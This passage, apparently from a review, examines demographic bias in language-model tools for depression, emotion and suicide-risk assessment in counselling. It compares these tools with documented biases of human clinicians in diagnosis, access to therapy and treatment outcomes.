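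Both problems can arise between languages. In *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis*, first-person singular pronouns made up about 7.5 per cent of English speakers' words, but 3.8 per cent of Italian speakers' and 3.5 per cent of Russian speakers'. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between these pronouns and the severity of depression in Korean patients. This may be because Korean speakers often leave out "I", but the patients all had bipolar disorder, which may also have weakened the link.

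Vocal markers have similar limits. Many systems measure how much a speaker's pitch varies, but *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) warns that this measure is likely to fail in tonal languages, where pitch helps distinguish words. Slower speech seems to be a more reliable marker across languages, at least European ones, since earlier research linked it to depression in English, Spanish and Dutch speakers.

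### Depression in Facebook posts

In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested whether the pronoun marker works equally well for Black and White English-speaking Americans. They recruited people who agreed to share their Facebook posts and fill in the PHQ-9, then selected 434 Black and 434 White participants with similar ages and genders. The median Black participant had written about 12,600 words and the median White participant about 14,300, so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain a large difference between the groups.

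White participants used "I" more often the more depressed they were, but Black participants did not. Black participants used "I" more overall, and their use varied from person to person about as much as White participants' did, which was enough for a link to appear. A tool that relied only on the pattern in White participants would therefore tend to overestimate depression in Black users and fail to identify which of them were depressed. Five of 23 themes of negative emotion, including worthlessness and self-criticism, were also linked to depression only in White participants.

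The researchers then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores from thousands of features, such as words, short phrases and topics. They trained one model on White participants' posts and another on Black participants' posts. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores for people whose posts were not used to train the model.

| Model learned from | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
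|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.39 means the predictions account for about 15 per cent of the variation in scores, while 0.13 means less than 2 per cent. Training on Black participants' own posts made no difference. Models that used numbers from BERT, an early language model, did slightly worse in all four comparisons.

De Freitas (2024) argued in a letter to the journal, *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, that the results may reveal more about Facebook than about Black people's language. Many people hide their feelings in public posts, and prejudice gives Black users a further reason to discuss mental illness only in private. Posts are also short and give a model less context than therapy sessions or text messages. De Freitas added that newer models have learned from far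 more varied text than BERT and might understand Black writers better.

In the original paper, Rai and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They suggested that depression may not show in Black people's language, or that it may show in features they had not measured, such as tone or speaking rate. They acknowledged that Facebook posts may not represent language in general and called for tests on speech. They also considered whether the questionnaire, the PHQ-9, was at fault, but cited earlier studies in which it measured depression in the same way across racial groups.

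Some evidence suggests that the setting matters. In *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression*, adults with symptoms completed eight language tasks. Five features were linked to depression, but only in three of the tasks, and the features differed between those tasks. If markers depend this much on the task, one that fails on Facebook might still work in a private conversation. Neither finding settles the question for Black clients. Answering it would require public and private writing from the same people.

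A second critic, Wang (2024), pointed out in *Large language models for depression prediction* that the model trained on Black participants' posts did better on White participants (0.20) than on Black ones (0.13). Models normally do best on the kind of text they learned from, so Wang thought this cast doubt on the results. But with 434 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be chance. The difference between 0.39 and 0.13 is about four standard errors, so chance is a much less likely explanation for it. Even if the smaller difference is real, it could mean that White users express depression more openly in posts, which would make them easier for any model to assess.

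Wang also argued that the researchers should have retrained BERT on the posts, or used a stronger model, before suggesting that depression may not show in Black people's language. This is a fair criticism of their explanation, but it doesn't account for the gap, because the same BERT method gave a correlation of 0.35 for White participants and 0.10 for Black participants. The finding looks sound for these Facebook posts but needs replication. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, a later study of autobiographical stories, describes the racial difference as "emerging evidence".

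### Clinical interviews

An interview about someone's mental health is closer to counselling than a Facebook post is. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, used transcripts of English interviews from DAIC-WOZ, a public collection in which an on-screen character named Ellie asks the questions. Of the 186 participants, 23 women and 19 men were classed as depressed based on the PHQ-8.

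To detect depression, the researchers used the interviews to fine-tune Mental-RoBERTa, the small model trained on Reddit posts about mental health. They also gave GPT-4o-mini one, three or five example interviews with the right answers and asked it to judge the others. The table shows each version's true positive rate, the share of depressed participants it identified.

| Version | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
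| Mental-RoBERTa | 39% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini, one example | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini, three examples | 73% | 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini, five examples | 77% | 79% |

GPT-4o-mini found many more of the depressed participants and had a smaller gap between men and women, but it raised more false alarms about men. When the model was given one example, 38 per cent of the men it flagged were depressed, compared with 67 per cent of the women. This is partly because fewer of the men in the collection were depressed. Its published balanced accuracy, which averages the share of depressed people it flagged and the share of other people it did not flag, implies that among people without depression, it wrongly flagged about 36 per cent of men and 23 per cent of women.

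Junias and colleagues measured equalised odds as one minus the gap in true positive rates, so false positives did not affect the score. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.93 out of 1 on this measure. But if a service sent every client the model flagged for an assessment, considerably more men than women would be assessed unnecessarily.

The researchers also tried two ways of making Mental-RoBERTa fairer. Instead of the average error over all participants, which ordinary training reduces, worst-group training reduces the error of whichever group is doing worst at the time:

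error to reduce = largest average error in any group

The other method keeps the ordinary error and adds a penalty for differences between groups, where λ sets the strength of the penalty:

error to reduce = ordinary error + λ × largest gap in error between two groups

Worst-group training raised the true positive rate to 73 per cent for men and 82 per cent for women, and slightly improved balanced accuracy for both. The effect of each method is clearer in the results by race. The false alarm rates in this table are calculated from the published true positive rates and balanced accuracies.

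| Training | African American | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: depressed people found | 46% | 0% | 71% |
| Ordinary: false alarms | 4% | 0% | 20% |
| Worst-group: depressed people found | 74% | 88% | 63% |
| Worst-group: false alarms | 29% | 31% | 33% |
| Gap penalty: depressed people found | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Gap penalty: false alarms | 85% | 84% | 84% |

After ordinary training, the model flagged White participants as depressed more often, whether or not they were. Worst-group training largely equalised false-alarm rates, and the model detected more of the depressed African American and Hispanic participants but fewer of the depressed White participants. With the gap penalty, the model flagged nearly everyone, so its results were almost equal across groups. It scored between 0.98 and 1.00 for equalised odds but would have been almost useless for screening.

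GPT-4o-mini also treated racial groups differently. With one example, its balanced accuracy was highest for African American participants, at 84 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for Hispanic participants and 66 per cent for White participants. This is not the pattern the Facebook results might suggest. True positive rates for African American and White participants differed by 26 percentage points. Junias and colleagues correctly conclude that racial disparities persist.

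They then gave GPT-4o-mini a guided prompt that listed signs of depression to look for, including frequent use of "I", the marker that had not worked for Black Facebook users. With one example, balanced accuracy for African American participants stayed at 84 per cent. With five examples, it fell from 81 to 74 per cent, but it also fell for White participants, from 67 to 62 per cent, so the list did not clearly disadvantage one group.

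An ethically framed prompt added instructions to avoid stereotypes and treat people equally regardless of gender, race or disability. When the prompt included one example, it reduced the gender gap in true positive rates from 7 points to 3. The researchers describe the original gap as statistically significant and the smaller one as not significant, but they report a p-value of 0.07 for the original gap. Neither prompt consistently reduced the racial gaps.

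All these percentages depend on very few people. Only three of the 28 Hispanic participants were depressed, so one missed case changes the true positive rate by 33 points. If a model misses all three, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate still extends up to about 71 per cent. Among the nine depressed African American participants, one missed case changes the rate by 11 points. Even the 7-point gender gap has a margin of error of about 25 points in either direction.

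The researchers also ran GPT-4o-mini 20 times under each condition and treated the runs as independent, so their p-values make the results look more certain than they are. The large improvement from Mental-RoBERTa to GPT-4o-mini is easier to believe than any of the gaps between groups.

Recordings raise a further problem, because a model can often detect a speaker's gender from their voice. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the audio from the same collection. In their training data, 38 per cent of women and 24 per cent of men were depressed, so a model could improve its predictions by treating a female voice as a sign of depression. They trained a second model to predict depression from gender alone, and subtracted the estimated effect of gender from the main model's score.

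They report that removing the effect of gender made the detector both fairer and more accurate. One strength of their test set is that about 30 per cent of each gender was depressed, so guessing from gender would not help. But it included only seven depressed women and seven depressed men, so missing one case lowered the detection rate for that gender by about 14 percentage points. Removing the effect of gender could also make risk scores less well calibrated in a service where depression is more common among women.

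### A larger test with smaller gaps

The company Ellipsis Health had much more data. It trained a language model, of an older type than today's chatbots, on people's spoken answers to an app's questions about subjects such as their home life and concerns (Rutowski, Shriberg and colleagues, 2024, *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models*). The researchers tested the model on 3,078 people with an average age of about 30, and on 161 people from a retirement community who took part in 687 sessions.

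The measure of performance was AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen depressed person a higher score than a randomly chosen person who is not depressed. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The AUC was 0.827 for women and 0.825 for men in the main test. It was 0.829 for White speakers, 0.815 for African American speakers and 0.788 for Hispanic speakers.

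These results support De Freitas's suggestion that Black people's depression may show in more private settings. The correlation of 0.13 for Black Facebook users converts roughly to an AUC of only 0.56. Spoken answers to direct questions evidently contained much more information about depression. The studies also used different models and amounts of training data, so privacy may explain only part of the improvement.

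Although the AUCs were similar, the model had higher error rates for African American speakers than for White speakers at the reported cut-off. Among speakers who were not depressed, it wrongly flagged about 38 per cent of African American speakers and 25 per cent of White speakers. Among those who were depressed, it missed 29 per cent and 24 per cent respectively. The test included 244 African American speakers. If about a fifth of them were depressed, as in the whole sample, the gap in false alarms is unlikely to be chance. The company's conclusion that the model showed "excellent portability" is therefore fair for how well it ranks speakers, but too generous for a service that acts on a cut-off.

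Age made a larger difference. In the retirement community, the AUC was 0.78 for people aged 46 to 65 and 0.69 for those over 65. The company had trained the model on younger speakers, but the questionnaire result itself may explain some of the errors. The AUC was 0.82 among residents who stayed on the same side of the PHQ-8 cut-off in every session and 0.61 among those who crossed it. A group with many borderline cases could therefore get less accurate results even if the model interpreted its language correctly.

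### Anger in African American Vernacular English

A model can also misread how a client feels. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested this with tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. A program scored 2.7 million tweets for features of African American Vernacular English, such as the use of "be" for habitual actions ("I be out every Friday"). The researchers selected 875 of them, about half with high scores, and had people label the emotions in each.

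Three African American speakers of the dialect labelled the high-scoring tweets, and nine other annotators helped them label the rest. Their background matters because outsiders often misread the dialect. Dorn and colleagues give the example of "You're a fool", which can be friendly banter among African Americans but may sound like an insult to White readers.

SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, falsely detected anger in 25 per cent of the tweets with few dialect features and 60 per cent of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake in about 12 per cent of cases overall, but it was 2.8 times as likely to do so when tweets were in the dialect, and four times as likely to miss joy. The other two stronger models tested falsely detected anger more than twice as often in the dialect.

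Swearing explains part of the problem. In this dialect, "ass" can simply intensify a description, as in "some random-ass bar". Such features influenced the models and the outside annotators more than they influenced the dialect speakers. For joy, anger and disgust, the models' labels also agreed more with the outsiders' labels than with the dialect speakers'. These results fit the idea that the models had learned to read the dialect as outsiders do, although the researchers did not trace this to particular training text.

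The use of different sets of annotators probably doesn't explain the gap. The models would have appeared to make more false alarms if the dialect speakers had been reluctant to label tweets as angry, but these annotators generally saw more anger than the outsiders did. A more serious limitation is that one person alone labelled about a quarter of the high-scoring tweets. The researchers also counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo gave it a score of just 0.05, which probably inflated its false alarms for both kinds of tweet.

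The two remedies tested had little effect. Latimer, a version of GPT trained further on community histories and other diverse texts, falsely detected anger 2.6 times as often in the dialect, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o-mini. Giving the models worked examples and explanations barely changed their overall accuracy.

Tweets are short and public, so the rates could differ in counselling, where a model has more context. The direction of the error is still worrying, because a client who jokes about a bad week could appear in the notes as hostile, and a service that tracks mood could miss that the client is feeling better.

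### Errors before the analysis begins

Most systems that analyse speech first turn it into text. If the transcript is wrong, a perfectly fair model will still judge the client by words they did not say. Engineers measure these mistakes with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

A few transcription errors can reverse the meaning of what a client says. Suppose a client says "I done stopped eating", where "done" marks a completed action, and the system writes "I don't stop eating". Two of the four words are wrong, and the warning sign now reads as a harmless remark. If "I be crying at night" becomes "I been crying at night", the transcript no longer makes clear that the client cries regularly. Speech recognisers use the frequency of word sequences to choose between similar sounds, so they may replace a dialect form with one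 that is more common in standard English.

Dorn and colleagues cite a test in which Zoom's automatic captions were significantly less accurate for African American Vernacular English, but they do not link those errors to any decision about mental health. Rutowski and colleagues used a commercial speech recogniser and name its errors as one possible reason their depression model did worse with older people. They did not compare its transcripts with human ones, so they could not separate transcription errors from errors in the model's analysis.

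Tests that use human transcripts leave out speech recognition errors. Chen, for example, used therapy transcripts that professional transcribers had made from recordings. A service that scores automatic transcripts could get worse results, particularly for clients whose accent or dialect the recogniser handles badly. A developer could measure the loss by running the same model on human and automatic transcripts of the same sessions and comparing the drop in accuracy for each group. A lower word error rate would not be enough reassurance, because it gives a missing "not" the same weight as a missing "um".

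### Session scores and suicide risk

Chen analysed 119,233 client utterances from 1,573 therapy sessions, but the sessions involved only 37 clients, too few to show how well a model scores clients from any one demographic group.

The published agreement figures combine all clients rather than separating them by demographic group, and some are low. When Chen used GPT-4o-mini, its agreement with human raters was 0.45 for fear, 0.47 for anxiety and 0.49 for depression, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These are among the emotions a counselling service would most want to track. Human raters may also share outsiders' tendency to mishear a dialect, so high agreement with them would not prove that the scores are fair.

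Hossain, Ostermann and colleagues (2025), in *AutoPsyC*, trained models to recognise inner conflicts, such as a struggle between dependence and independence, in 141 diagnostic interviews, 120 with women and 21 with men. The researchers kept the proportions of men and women similar in their training and test sets, which makes the overall result more stable but does not show whether that result applies to both groups. With this balance, a model that was right about 80 per cent of people overall could be right about 85 per cent of the women and only about 51 per cent of the men.

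How people express themselves also affects models that assess suicide risk. De Freitas reports earlier work in which many apps responded more appropriately to an explicit statement such as "I want to cut myself" than to a vaguer one such as "I just want to suffer". If people in one group are more likely to hint at self-harm than to state it, such a model will miss more of their risk. Goel and colleagues found little difference between identities in how often chat models recognised suicide risk, but the clients in their test all used the same words apart from the sentence about identity, so the test could not detect a disparity that comes from how people describe their distress.

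Testing risk prediction directly means following real clients, very few of whom will attempt suicide. Suppose 1 per cent of a service's 10,000 clients do so within a year. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the clients would have about five cases, so one missed case would change the true positive rate for that group by 20 percentage points. Estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points either way would require nearly 100 cases, or almost 10,000 clients from that group alone.

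The records would also have to be equally complete for every group. If a service learns of suicide attempts only from hospitals, it will miss attempts by clients who avoid hospital because of cost, language or immigration status. A model that rated those clients as low risk would then appear correct.

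## Known biases of human clinicians, and how models compare

Whether a language model would make a service fairer depends partly on how the service's clinicians already treat different groups. Researchers have studied clinicians through medical records, calls and emails from invented clients, written or filmed cases, and therapy outcomes. These methods often produce different results. For example, studies of records find large racial gaps in diagnosis, while several experiments with identical cases have found small gaps or none.

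### Schizophrenia diagnoses

The best-documented gap is in schizophrenia diagnosis. Olbert, Nagendra and Buck (2018), in *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis*, combined 55 sets of American results and found that the odds of this diagnosis were 2.42 times as high for Black people as for White people, with a plausible range of 1.59 to 3.66.

As in the eating disorder experiment, an odds ratio can make a gap look larger than a ratio of probabilities does. Among psychiatric inpatients in three American cities in the 1990s, 45 per cent of Black patients and 19 per cent of White patients had a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Black patients were therefore 2.4 times as likely to have the diagnosis, although the odds ratio is about 3.5.

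If the gap came mainly from careless or impressionistic interviews, it should shrink when clinicians ask set questions and apply fixed criteria. Olbert and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.77 with such structured interviews and 2.43 without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. *The weaponization of medicine* points out that nobody knows whether the structured interviews took account of culture, or whether the interviewers had any training in doing so. Even in a structured interview, the interviewer has to judge whether a Black man who thinks the police are watching him has a delusion or a reasonable worry.

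A study that hid patients' race provides better evidence of bias. Researchers removed ethnic cues from the interview transcripts and medical records of 195 patients, and two psychiatrists who read them agreed that 79 of the patients had a mood disorder such as depression or bipolar disorder. Among these 79, the Black men were significantly more likely than the other patients to have been diagnosed with a schizophrenia-type disorder, both by clinicians who knew their race and in structured interviews.

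Differences in symptoms are a rival explanation. *Racial differences in the diagnosis of psychosis* (1996) compared Black and White patients with a structured rating scale and found more severe psychotic symptoms in the Black patients but similar mood symptoms in both groups. The difference was clearest in "first-rank" symptoms, such as hearing voices that comment on one's actions, which psychiatrists have traditionally linked with schizophrenia. The researchers suggest that these symptoms led clinicians to stray from the official criteria. If so, the clinicians made errors, but in response to symptoms and not directly to race.

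However, the people who rate symptoms may be biased themselves. In research led by Michael Gara and reported in Psychiatric News (2012), Black patients were still more likely to receive a schizophrenia-type diagnosis after the researchers adjusted for serious mood disorders. The researchers concluded that clinicians may give psychotic symptoms too much weight in Black patients. In the study of inpatients in three cities, the gap shrank considerably after adjustment for how honest each patient seemed to the interviewer. This could mean that interviewers distrusted Black patients and that this distrust influenced their diagnoses. But a person with paranoid thoughts may also seem guarded, so the impression of dishonesty could partly result from the illness.

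Van der Ven, Olino and colleagues (2024), in *Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US*, studied diagnoses as well as unusual experiences, such as hearing voices, that people report in surveys and clinics. Black people had higher odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis than White people, with an odds ratio of 2.07, similar to the earlier estimate. They also reported slightly more psychotic symptoms and experiences, by 0.10 standard deviations. Because the gap appears even without a diagnosis, the researchers argue that clinicians' bias cannot fully explain it, and that the effects of racism on people's lives should also be considered.

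A difference of 0.10 standard deviations is too small to account for the gap in diagnoses on its own. If these experiences follow a bell curve and the most extreme 1 per cent of White people have schizophrenia, moving the curve up by 0.10 standard deviations would give Black people a rate of only 1.3 per cent, whereas an odds ratio of 2.07 implies about 2 per cent. Latinx people reported even more of these experiences (0.15 standard deviations above White people), but their odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis were not significantly higher. These comparisons are rough, because mild experiences in a survey may not be a good guide to severe illness. But they suggest that something else affects Black patients, which could be clinicians' judgement, hardship that raises the risk of severe illness, or how people reach hospital.

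The gap is larger in England, where pooled studies found that both Black African and Black Caribbean people had more than five times the majority population's risk of a schizophrenia diagnosis. People in the "White Other" category, many of whom are migrants from Europe, also had about twice the majority's risk. Prejudice against Black patients cannot explain the higher risk in this group, but the strains of migration might.

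Bias therefore probably contributes to the gap in schizophrenia diagnoses, but the odds ratios of 2 and 2.4 don't measure how much. They also reflect differences in illness and circumstances, so comparing a model's racial gap with them does not compare it with clinician bias alone.

### Assessment and treatment in South London

Clients can also miss out on care before anyone makes a diagnosis. In *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users*, Harwood, Rhead and colleagues (2023) followed 85,800 people referred between 2013 and 2016 to what is now NHS Talking Therapies. About 65 per cent had an assessment, and 70 per cent of those assessed went on to at least one treatment session, so fewer than half of the people referred received any treatment.

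People from almost every ethnic minority group were less likely than White British people to have an assessment. Among those assessed, people from the minority groups were also less likely to start treatment. These gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, year and borough.

The groups also arrived by different routes. Compared with White British people, Black African and Asian people had about a third lower odds of referring themselves rather than going through a GP. Black Caribbean people had almost twice the odds of coming through a community service, a category that included job centres, charities, prisons and probation. Someone referred by a probation officer may be less willing to attend than someone who asked for help, and may have waited longer for it. The researchers had no usable data on income and could not establish how much each group needed treatment. The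 recorded reasons for not being treated, such as dropping out or declining, were broadly similar across groups.

The result for people in the "Other" ethnic category depends on how missing data are handled. Ethnicity was missing for 18.5 per cent of people overall, and for 34 per cent in Southwark. Staff recorded it at triage or at the first assessment, so people who were never assessed were probably more likely to have none recorded. When the researchers filled the gaps using census figures, people in the "Other" category had 45 per cent lower odds of an assessment than White British people. When they used only complete records, the odds were 10 per cent higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results for the larger groups were in the same direction with both methods and are more dependable.

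### Calls and emails from invented clients

In field experiments, researchers invent the clients, so illness and referral route do not differ between groups. In *Sorry, I'm Not Accepting New Patients* (Kugelmass, 2016), 320 psychotherapists in New York City each received two voicemails, one month apart, from a Black caller and a White caller of the same class and gender. All the callers mentioned symptoms of depression or anxiety, asked for a weekday evening appointment and named an insurance plan that the therapist accepted. The therapists worked alone, so no receptionist could have decided for them.

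Actors signalled race by name and accent, and class by vocabulary and grammar. Black working-class callers spoke African American Vernacular English, and White working-class callers had a strong New York accent.

| Caller | Calls | Offers of any appointment | Calls needed for one offer, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, middle-class | 160 | 45 (28%) | 4 |
| Black, middle-class | 160 | 27 (17%) | 6 |
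| White, working-class | 160 | 13 (8%) | 12 |
| Black, working-class | 160 | 12 (8%) | 13 |

Princeton University's *Calls for help* (2016) reports that class affected whether therapists offered callers an appointment more than race did, and that race made a difference only for middle-class callers. Therapists offered an appointment to the Black middle-class woman in 21 per cent of cases and to the Black middle-class man in 13 per cent. The White middle-class woman was offered the evening appointment she had asked for by 20 per cent of the therapists she called, while the Black working-class man was offered one by only one of 80.

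The evidence on class is stronger than the evidence on race. One actor voiced both the middle-class and working-class callers of each race and gender, so differences between the actors' natural voices cannot explain the class gap. But each race had only one actor of each gender, so if the White actors simply sounded warmer, the results would look like racial discrimination. Kugelmass reduced this risk by having online survey workers rate the recordings for authenticity and quality before choosing which to use.

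About a third of the therapists' return messages asked the client to call back without offering or refusing an appointment. Kugelmass counted these as no offer. There were almost as many of these messages as offers, so the gaps could have been larger or smaller if the conversations had continued.

The experiment also cannot show the therapists' reasons. They may have held stereotypes about working-class clients, preferred people like themselves, or expected some clients to miss appointments or insurance co-payments. Kugelmass considered whether therapists doubted their ability to help someone from a different background, but none said so in their messages.

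Cost would probably widen the gap in ordinary practice, where clients have different insurance. Medical Xpress (2024) describes research that found that few of the mental health professionals listed as taking new Medicaid patients could be reached. A group that relies more on Medicaid would find it harder to get care even if every therapist treated callers equally.

Fumarco, Harrell and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Identity, Race, and Ethnicity-based Discrimination in Access to Mental Health Care*, emailed 1,000 American providers once each through a therapist directory between January and May 2020. In the emails, clients' names signalled race or ethnicity, and half of the clients added that they were transgender or non-binary and wanted a "trans-friendly" therapist. A positive response meant the offer of an appointment, a consultation or a phone call.

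| Client | Cisgender | Transgender or non-binary |
|---|---|---|
| White | 61.5% | 54.2% |
| African American | 60.7% | 50.0% |
| All clients | 60.6% | 52.8% |

In these raw figures, transgender and non-binary clients did 7.8 percentage points worse than cisgender clients, a statistically significant gap, while race made no significant difference. After the researchers adjusted for the state, week and day of each email, the overall gap by gender identity disappeared, and African American and Hispanic clients did about 13 points worse than White clients. In the adjusted figures, White transgender and non-binary clients appeared to do about 10 points better than White cisgender clients, although they had done 7 points worse in the raw figures.

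Such adjustments should not change the results much in an experiment that assigns identities at random. They may have done so here because each invented client wrote to several providers in one area, so particular identities may have coincided with particular places and weeks. The pandemic also began halfway through the experiment. The researchers conclude that discrimination falls mainly on transgender and non-binary people of colour. The raw figures partly support this, since African American transgender and non-binary clients had the lowest rate, but the finding that White transgender clients face no discrimination depends heavily on the adjustment.

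The research team now treats this experiment as a pilot. Button, Harrell and colleagues (2026) have published a plan for a much larger one. They calculate that they need 7,916 independent messages to reliably detect a four-point gap between cisgender clients and transgender or non-binary ones. Each invented client will have private insurance, have Medicaid or offer to pay out of pocket. Some will mention work stress or a recent move, so that therapists are less likely to assume that the client's problem is about being transgender.

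### The same case with a different patient

Vignette experiments on clinicians resemble the paired tests that researchers run on models. In the best-known one, from 1988, Loring and Powell asked 290 psychiatrists to diagnose two clear cases, one of schizophrenia and one of dependent personality disorder. They varied the patient's race and sex. The psychiatrists were most often right when they weren't told either. Both Black and White psychiatrists gave Black patients more severe diagnoses, including paranoid schizophrenia.

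Later experiments have often failed to find this pattern. In one, 342 health professionals rated how likely six diagnoses were for a man described as either "born locally" or "born locally to Jamaican parents", and the wording made no difference. In another, 321 psychiatrists watched an actor play an older patient with depression. The share who correctly diagnosed major depression was 73 per cent for a White woman, 83 per cent for a White man, 80 per cent for a Black woman and 88 per cent for a Black man. With the genders combined, it was about 84 per cent for Black patients and 78 per cent for White patients. With a sample of this size, a gap of more than a few points against Black patients is unlikely.

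Some of these psychiatrists' other judgements did depend on the patient's race and gender. They guessed that Black patients were poorer, and thought the Black woman was less likely than the Black man to take her medication. But they recommended antidepressants equally often for all groups.

One review of vignette experiments found limited evidence that White patients were somewhat more likely to be diagnosed with schizophrenia or personality disorder, the reverse of Loring and Powell's result. For depression, it found fairly good evidence that ethnicity made no difference. Judgements about psychological therapy differed by ethnicity more consistently. This fits other experiments that Kugelmass describes, in which psychiatrists rated Black patients as less "psychologically minded" than otherwise equivalent White patients, and trainee therapists expected poor and working-class clients to be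 less pleasant to work with.

Clinicians in vignette experiments may show less bias than clinicians do in practice, because they know they are being studied and because those who volunteer may be unusually interested in fairness. Kugelmass notes that in some laboratory studies as few as 2 per cent of the clinicians invited took part. Vignettes also miss any bias in which questions clinicians ask or whether they believe the answers. This could explain why the gaps between groups are large in records but small in vignettes, but so could real differences in illness.

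### Results in therapy

Some therapists may help one group more than another even when everyone gets an appointment and the right diagnosis. Imel, Baldwin and colleagues (2011), in *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Therapist Effectiveness*, tested this using the results of 582 teenagers in a trial of treatment for cannabis problems. Some therapists were more effective overall, and the gap in results between White and ethnic minority clients also varied by therapist.

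It is hard to identify which therapists treat racial groups unequally. Suppose a therapist has treated 20 White clients and 10 Black clients, and half of each group would normally recover. The recovery rates of the two groups could differ by 35 percentage points by chance. A service may also send its most difficult cases to certain therapists, or clients in one group may have less money and time for treatment. An average gap across a whole service is easier to measure, but it can hide therapists who do equally well with clients of every group.

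### Whether models inherit clinicians' biases

Many writers claim that language models inherit clinicians' biases. If this were generally true, models should favour and neglect the same groups as clinicians do. The table compares the two on tasks where there is some evidence about both. The figures on anorexia and depression come from McCalla and colleagues, who gave ten models ambiguous eating disorder cases. They also report the human patterns shown beside these figures, which come from earlier research.

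| Judgement | Clinicians | Models | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anorexia in men | Overlook it more than in women | Diagnosed it in 30% of men and 18% of women | Opposite |
| Anorexia in Black and Latine patients | Overlook it more than in White patients | Diagnosed it in 16% and 7%, compared with 25% of White patients | Same |
| Anorexia in Asian patients | Overlook it more in ethnic minorities | Diagnosed it in 46%, compared with 25% of White patients | Opposite |
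| Anorexia in poorer patients | Overlook it more than in richer patients | Diagnosed it in 20% of low-income and 27% of high-income patients | Same |
| Depression in women | Diagnose it more than in men | Diagnosed it in 37% of women and 49% of men | Opposite |
| Schizophrenia in Black patients | Diagnose it more than in White patients | Changed diagnoses little when a case stated race, but no case described a White patient | No fair comparison |
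| Hostility in Black clients | Gave higher ratings after exposure to racial stereotypes | Falsely detected anger more often in African American Vernacular English | Same, but on different tasks |
| Access to help | Offered fewer appointments to Black middle-class callers | Were slightly more likely to advise most non-White groups to seek care | No fair comparison |

The models showed the opposite bias to clinicians on three of the five judgements about anorexia and depression, so they cannot simply have copied clinicians' decisions. Some groups were exceptions to the averages. Among Latine patients, the models diagnosed anorexia in 1 per cent of men and 14 per cent of women, an extreme form of the pattern seen in human clinicians.

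A model that shows the same bias as clinicians may not have learned it from them. The idea that eating disorders mainly affect affluent White women is common in magazines, films and online discussion as well as in clinics, and a model could have learned it from any of these.

Some of the apparent reversals may come from the choice of human baseline. Men with anorexia are less likely to be recognised in practice partly because fewer of them seek help, whereas the men in the vignettes had already reached a clinician. In the filmed experiment on depression, the odds of psychiatrists diagnosing major depression were 1.8 times as high for a man as for a woman, a difference in the same direction as the models' bias. The models would therefore appear to share clinicians' bias if compared with that experiment, but to reverse it if compared with the usual pattern in clinics.

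A fair comparison would give clinicians and models the same cases and vary the same demographic details. Gabriel and colleagues came close to this design when they gave paired posts to GPT-4 and to crowd workers, but the workers were not clinicians and wrote replies instead of making diagnoses. In a study of clinicians, each participant should see only one version of a case, because a second would reveal the purpose of the test. If each clinician judged one case, the study would need nearly 800 clinicians to detect a 10-point racial gap in a diagnosis that about half of the patients receive. Loring and Powell divided 290 psychiatrists between several versions.

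The researchers would also have to decide whether to compare the model with the average clinician or with individual clinicians. A thousand answers from one model are more like one clinician's repeated opinions than an average over 800 clinicians. A model could have a smaller gap in how it treats demographic groups than the average clinician and still have a larger gap than half of the clinicians.

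### One model or many clinicians

One model can repeat the same error for everyone who uses it. If a million members of a group consult a model and it wrongly steers 2 per cent of them away from treatment, that is 20,000 people. A biased therapist with 50 clients can do the same to only a few.

A second opinion also helps less if it comes from the same source. Suppose each clinician misses a certain illness in 30 per cent of the clients in a group who have it, and their mistakes are independent. Two clinicians will both miss it in 9 per cent of those clients. If the clients instead ask a model with the same miss rate twice, and its mistakes depend on the case and not on chance, the risk stays at 30 per cent.

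However, clinicians do not make mistakes independently, because they share textbooks, training and stereotypes. Differences between clinicians do not remove a bias that most of them have. The working-class callers in New York could try other therapists, but they faced similarly low odds with each one. Models also differ from one another. When McCalla and colleagues compared pairs of models on the ambiguous cases, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.01, barely better than chance, to 0.84. But all ten models were more likely overall to diagnose depression in Black patients than in White ones, so switching models would not have removed that tendency.

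The argument in favour of models is that researchers can examine them far more thoroughly than clinicians. Kugelmass could call each therapist only twice without arousing suspicion, which is enough to estimate discrimination among therapists in general but not to identify which ones discriminate. Researchers can give a model thousands of paired cases in a day, repeat each one, and find the combinations of traits for which it does worst. Button and colleagues need 7,916 messages for their experiment on therapists, which would be a fairly ordinary number for a test of a model.

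Developers can also change a model for all its users at once. For example, Goel and colleagues' crisis instructions made replies much less likely to blame a marginalised identity. Structured interviews are a much older attempt to standardise clinicians' judgement, but they have not clearly reduced the racial gap in schizophrenia diagnoses.

This advantage is real only if somebody runs the tests and acts on the results. A paired test detects bias only for the groups, cues and tasks that its designers included, and correcting one bias can make another worse. A developer may replace the model a month after an auditor has approved it. The scale argument for models is therefore strong for a service that tests each new version for the kinds of clients it serves before using it, but weak for a general chatbot that nobody has checked for counselling.

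### When clinicians see a biased suggestion

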